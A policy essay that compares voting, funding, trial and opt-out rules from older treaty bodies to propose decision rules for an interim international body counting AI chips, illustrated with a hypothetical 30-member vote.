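Members will argue about which class a decision belongs to. The UN Security Council has the same problem, since a permanent member's negative vote does not block a procedural decision, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024) explains. The test ban commission treats a question as substantive when its class is in doubt. An AI body that copied this rule would move every doubtful question up to the class with the strongest protection, so its founding text should list the decisions in each class. The classes would have failed if delegations still spent more time arguing about a decision's class than about the decision itself.

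### Special majorities in three older texts

The rule in the third row of the table protects two named states without requiring unanimity. Older treaties do the same for powerful or outnumbered states in several other ways.

The Assembly elects the 36 members of the seabed Authority's Council in groups. Four members come from the main consumers or importers of the minerals, four from the largest investors and four from the major exporters. Each of these three groups forms a voting chamber, and the developing countries that represent special interests or regions form a fourth. When consensus fails, a decision of substance needs two thirds of the members voting, and a majority of any one chamber can block it.

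The website UNCLOS Debate traces chambers to the Nixon administration, which proposed them in 1970 to protect minorities while keeping one vote for each country. A chamber protects an interest that several states share. Blocking a decision in a chamber of four takes three votes, so the United States, which has a reserved place in the consumers' chamber, would need two of the other three members to vote with it.

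The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a substance by a two-thirds vote "as a last resort", according to the text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. The London Amendment also requires a majority among the developing countries that use little of the controlled substances per person and a majority among all the other parties, so neither group can impose a limit on the other.

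Before 1990 the Protocol's safeguard was that the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the substances. An AI body could copy this by counting computing capacity. But if the United States had more than half of the members' capacity, it could block any decision alone, and China could not. Members would also need to agree on each country's capacity before they could count the votes, although checking those figures would be one of the body's main tasks.

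Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a decision of substance, which needs nine of the 15 votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member that dislikes a resolution can abstain and let it pass, according to the United Nations' *Voting System*. Resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with one permanent member in favour and four abstaining, as The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* records. An AI text should require that no key state votes against a decision, because "concurring" could also mean that every key state must vote yes.

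The UN Charter also makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Security Council votes on certain ways of settling it peacefully. Drafters could adapt this rule to stop a state from voting on whether inspectors should visit its own data centres. The draft by Scher and colleagues appears to require consensus in its council to approve challenge inspections, which would let either key state block an inspection of itself. The United States and China would probably insist on this veto in an interim body, but it would badly weaken the checks in a permanent one.

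Small differences in wording can decide who is protected. If the founders put the United States and China in a chamber of their own, the seabed wording would let the chamber stop a decision only when a majority of it was opposed, so both countries would have to vote no. Under the Montreal wording, a decision would need a majority within the chamber, so either country could block it by voting no. If one abstained, the other's yes would be enough.

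### A vote in a body of thirty

To illustrate the differences, suppose a body of 30 members votes on a procedure for counting AI chips. Each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and inspectors would check the chips' location, type and serial numbers. The United States and 21 others vote yes, China and three others vote no, and four members abstain.

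| Rule | What the procedure needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No formal objection | Fails |
| CTBTO rule | 18 of the 26 members voting yes or no | Passes with 22, or 85 per cent |
| Agreement of both key states | The same 18, and no vote against from the United States or China | Fails |
| Seabed wording, with a chamber of the four members that have the most chips | The same 18, and fewer than three of the four against | Passes, unless the other two both vote with China |
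| Montreal wording, with eight large hosts and 22 others | The same 18, and a majority in each group | Depends on which states object |

In the last row, the total is 22 to 4 either way, but the outcome depends on how many of the four objectors are large hosts. If all four are, the hosts split four to four and the procedure fails. If three are and the other is a small country, the hosts approve it five to three and it passes.

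Chambers and groups would therefore protect China only when others shared its objection. China might accept that on questions where it expected other states to agree with it, such as how much small states pay, but it is unlikely to do so for a method that requires inspectors to enter its data centres.

Under the rule that protects both key states, China could also abstain instead of blocking the procedure. The procedure would then pass by 22 to 3, and China's government could say that it had not approved it. A reluctant state can similarly stay silent under consensus, but the other three objectors could still block the text. Under the key-state rule, only the United States or China could block it alone.

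### What is left if China walks out

Suppose that China leaves after losing the vote under the CTBTO rule. The procedure stands, with support from 22 of the 25 remaining members that voted yes or no (88 per cent), but it no longer covers any data centres in China. If members paid according to the United Nations scale, the body would also lose about a fifth of its income. The United States would probably refuse to let inspectors count American chips while nobody counted Chinese ones. The body could then be left with 28 countries and a sound method, but without access to the two countries that matter most.

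If the procedure fails under consensus or the key-state rule, all 30 members remain and can revise the text. But they have no procedure to use in the meantime, and China knows that it can block the next version too. After a few such votes, the United States might decide that the body was wasting its time and leave. A veto makes a state that would otherwise be outvoted less likely to leave, but it can make that state's rival more likely to do so.

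China would not necessarily leave if it were outvoted. The OPCW's members outvoted Russia 82 to 24 in June 2018 to give the organisation the power to say who was responsible for chemical attacks, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy*. Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports that Russia had used its Security Council veto to stop earlier investigators, and that its UN ambassador called any attempt to replace them through another forum "illegitimate".

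That November, Russia and China proposed a delay and lost by 82 to 30 (Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*). Russia and Iran then insisted on the OPCW's first ever vote on its budget. Members adopted the budget by 99 to 27 (LatestLY's *Russia fails to block chemical arms body's new powers*), with China among those voting against it (Batemans Bay Post's *Russia fails to curb new powers of OPCW*). Neither Russia nor China left the organisation.

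The majority got its investigators, but the dispute spread to other business. The OPCW's report records that members had needed a vote even to adopt the agenda of the June session. Sanders-Zakre (2018) reports in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* that the November review conference ended without an agreed document.

This is weak evidence about how China would react to losing a vote on AI. The new investigators would look into attacks in Syria, so they did not need access to Russian or Chinese sites. Leaving would also have meant giving up a treaty that was in force. But a chip count would apply to China directly, and China would lose little more than a seat by leaving an interim body.

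A notice period could give everyone time to reconsider. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which a departing country must also hand over its large chip clusters or put them permanently out of use. No government would accept that condition on its chips from a temporary body. Governments might accept six months' notice and a duty to keep paying their share of the costs until they leave. The body could not enforce even these terms, but a government that had agreed to them would find it harder to explain leaving without notice.

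For methods used inside a key state's own data centres, the example favours the rule that protects both key states.

### Where the money comes from

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members of the Executive Council pay, which at first means the United States and China. Each would partly control the body it paid for, so neither could complain that governments without a stake were spending its money. But if they paid equal shares and one stopped, the body would lose half its income. The United Nations scale spreads the risk better, although the two would still owe about 42 per cent between them.

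Voluntary contributions are the fastest way to start, because no one has to agree on how to divide the costs. But they also let donors choose what the body works on, so it would be running two national projects if every trial of one method had an American sponsor and every trial of another had a Chinese one.

The United Nations budget covered the International Seabed Authority's administrative costs until the end of the year after the 1994 Agreement entered into force, and the Authority's members paid from then on. Starting with United Nations funding can save a new secretariat from spending its first year collecting money. But governments that did not join would be paying for a body in which they had no vote, an objection the United States raised in 1982.

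The 1994 Agreement also gives the largest contributors control over spending but not over other decisions. A 15-member Finance Committee includes the five largest contributors while the Authority depends on members' payments. The committee decides matters of substance by consensus, and the Council and Assembly must base their financial decisions on its recommendations. Any one of the five can therefore hold up a budget, but this power does not extend to technical rules.

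An AI body could combine a committee like this with a rule that the existing budget continues automatically if members cannot agree on a new one. The 1994 Agreement has no such rule. Without one, a single large contributor could threaten to block the budget, leaving the secretariat with no legal authority to spend.

If last year's budget continued automatically whenever members failed to agree on a new one, members that wanted a freeze could get one by refusing every proposal. With prices rising by 3 per cent a year, a five-year freeze would cut what the budget could buy by about 14 per cent. The shortfall could be larger for a new body. If it had 20 million dollars in its first year and needed 60 million in its third, when it planned to start trials in data centres, repeating the first budget would leave it with a third of what it needed. It would also have no previous budget to repeat in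 its first year.

Founders can answer most of this objection by putting the first three or four budgets in the founding text. If members later failed to agree on a budget, the planned sum would apply, adjusted for prices. Governments would have to negotiate hardest at the start, when they know least about the costs, and some would ask for a low figure to be safe. Fixing the budgets in advance also wouldn't stop a government from approving the budget and then not paying. The first warning of this would probably be the secretariat using its reserve to pay salaries every autumn.

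### Who may adopt procedures on trial

The full membership could keep the right to approve every technical procedure, even for a trial. This is the safest option for governments with secrets, but also the slowest. It would be failing if the secretariat had trained inspectors and working instruments but no approved procedures to test them with.

The head of the secretariat could act alone in urgent cases. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General can immediately change some technical limits, such as how much computing power a training run may use, if waiting would create a security risk. The change ends after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The short period limits the damage from a mistake, but it also means that a government that dislikes a change has to wait only a month for it to end if the Council doesn't approve it.

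Under the 1994 Agreement, delay has the opposite effect for mining applications. The Legal and Technical Commission decides by simple majority whether to recommend a plan of work. The Council normally has 60 days to reject the recommendation, which requires two thirds of those voting and a majority in every chamber. If the Council does nothing, the plan counts as approved.

This rule gives a technical committee great power. If the committee recommended the chip-counting procedure and only 9 of the 26 members voting supported it, the other 17 would make up 65 per cent, too few to reject it. The rule may be reasonable for approving a mining company that has met published conditions and wants to begin. It would be a strange way to adopt an inspection method that most members opposed, but an AI body could use it to approve laboratories or certify a measuring instrument.

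The secretariat could run trials of inspection methods until members adopted a final procedure. The OPCW's secretariat settled many open questions through practice, and Feakes and Kenyon thought this sometimes worked better than diplomacy had during the preparations.

Governments would have good reason to doubt that a trial procedure would stay temporary. Once inspectors had trained with it and companies had adapted to it, replacing it would be expensive. Members that liked it could also block every alternative, so the secretariat would in effect have made the rule. A government might also fear that a rival would use trial results as evidence against it.

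A time limit on trial procedures would make it harder for supporters to keep them in place by refusing to negotiate replacements, but it would also let opponents refuse to negotiate until the procedures expired. A fair compromise would be a limit of eighteen months that members could extend once by a two-thirds vote, provided that the extension applied only in countries that wanted it. Eighteen months is a guess, and a method for checking software might need less time than one for inspecting buildings.

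The trials would also need the host's written consent, and the rules should forbid members from using the results to accuse the host of a violation. These conditions make a trial less realistic, because the host knows it will face no consequences, but a trial probably couldn't be held without them. If the secretariat had to renew the same trial a third time, the members would be using it to avoid a decision.

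### Staying out without blocking

A government that objects to an activity could stay out and let the others go ahead. The London Amendment has a rule like this. The parties to the Montreal Protocol were to draw up lists of products containing ozone-depleting substances. Each party then had to ban imports of the listed products from countries outside the Protocol unless it had objected to the list, and one party's objection did not release the others.

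In the body of 30, China could refuse to take part in the chip count while the 22 supporters, and any abstainers that wished, tried it in their own countries. They would learn how long a count took and whether it exposed trade secrets, and China could see the results before deciding whether to take part. That would be more useful than a blocked text or an adopted one that had caused China to leave.

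The objection is that an import ban still achieves much of its purpose if one country stays out, whereas a chip count without China would miss a large share of the chips it was meant to find. The United States would then have a good reason to stay out too. If members could also choose which activities to join, they might all take part in the training courses and none in the inspections.

Founders could limit the damage from opt-outs by deciding in advance which activities a state may stay out of. They could make trials and research optional, but should require every state to make a basic declaration of its large data centres, because without it the secretariat would not know which centres it was missing. A state that stayed out of an activity should lose its vote on how the others carried it out, but should keep paying its share of the cost. Otherwise it could withdraw its money along with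 its experts, as the United States did from the test ban's inspection work in 2001.

The United States and China could also agree to reciprocity, so that American sites would be open to a method only if Chinese sites were, and vice versa. Neither could then gain from the other's participation while keeping its own sites closed. Smaller countries would have no such protection, and some of them would notice that only smaller countries' chips had been counted.

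### A bilateral arrangement instead

The United States and China might prefer to do all this between themselves. They already have a dialogue, and neither would have to explain its objections to 28 other governments. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed, without any international body, that AI should not have control of nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, saw signs that the Trump administration might want to move away from multilateral governance. They also found that the two countries disagreed about the role of the United Nations.

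This option has good precedent in arms control. Under the treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles, each side verified the other's compliance itself, and the agreements let it gather enough evidence to do so. Two governments with experienced intelligence services may see little need for a secretariat. They could also change a procedure within days if both wanted to.

A bilateral arrangement would leave three gaps. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, so the two countries could not fully track new supply by watching each other. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. And a company in a third country could continue work that the two had agreed to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, though they warn that this is uncertain. They argue for a worldwide halt, so they have a reason to stress this danger, but any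 limit that covers only two countries would carry it.

These gaps matter less if the agreement only requires the two governments to notify each other of large training runs or exchange test results. An interim body with its own staff would then be hard to justify, and a drafter should say so. If the agreement limits how many chips anyone may use, other countries will eventually have to take part, and their governments will want some say in the methods.

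The two governments could begin with a bilateral agreement and let a small technical body test the methods in willing third countries. The danger is that they would settle everything important between themselves and then offer other governments a finished text. Those governments might still accept it, because they would have little chance of getting anything better. To keep some influence, they could ask for a date by which the technical body would become an organisation with its own members.

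### Where the older treaties are a poor guide

AI changes much faster than the subjects of the older commissions. Each year, better algorithms and data let developers get more out of the same amount of computing. A chip count would therefore become a worse measure of what a country could build, even if it were accurate. In response, Scher and colleagues propose that a government have five days to answer a concern, half the maximum under the chemical weapons convention, and that the parties review the agreement every three years. Those times may still be too long, but if the procedure changed every few months, inspectors would have no stable text to train from.

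AI hardware keeps changing, which is the best argument for letting a secretariat try out procedures before every member has agreed on them. The test ban network could wait twenty years for its first certified Chinese station because nuclear explosions do not change.

The role of private companies distinguishes AI from nuclear tests and chemical weapons more than speed does. Governments carried out most nuclear tests and owned most chemical weapons, but companies own most AI chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars at 2025 prices, so the owners covered could include small firms and universities as well as large AI laboratories. A chip count might involve thousands of owners, whereas the test ban commission deals with 89 host governments.

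A government's vote does not bind those owners. Before the treaty is in force, a country may have no law that lets inspectors into a private data centre, so a company could refuse them even if its government had voted yes. The Chemical Weapons Convention had a milder form of this problem even after it took effect. Its members needed national laws to make companies comply, and the United States did not pass one until 1998, a year after it ratified.

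An interim body would therefore need contracts with companies as well as the agreement of states. The contracts could cover what inspectors may see, how they protect it, and who pays if a visit interrupts the company's work. Drafters could let the secretariat sign them without a vote on each one, as long as the host government agreed. Without such contracts, companies might refuse to let inspectors in, even if the members had spent two years on a procedure for counting chips and adopted it by a comfortable majority.
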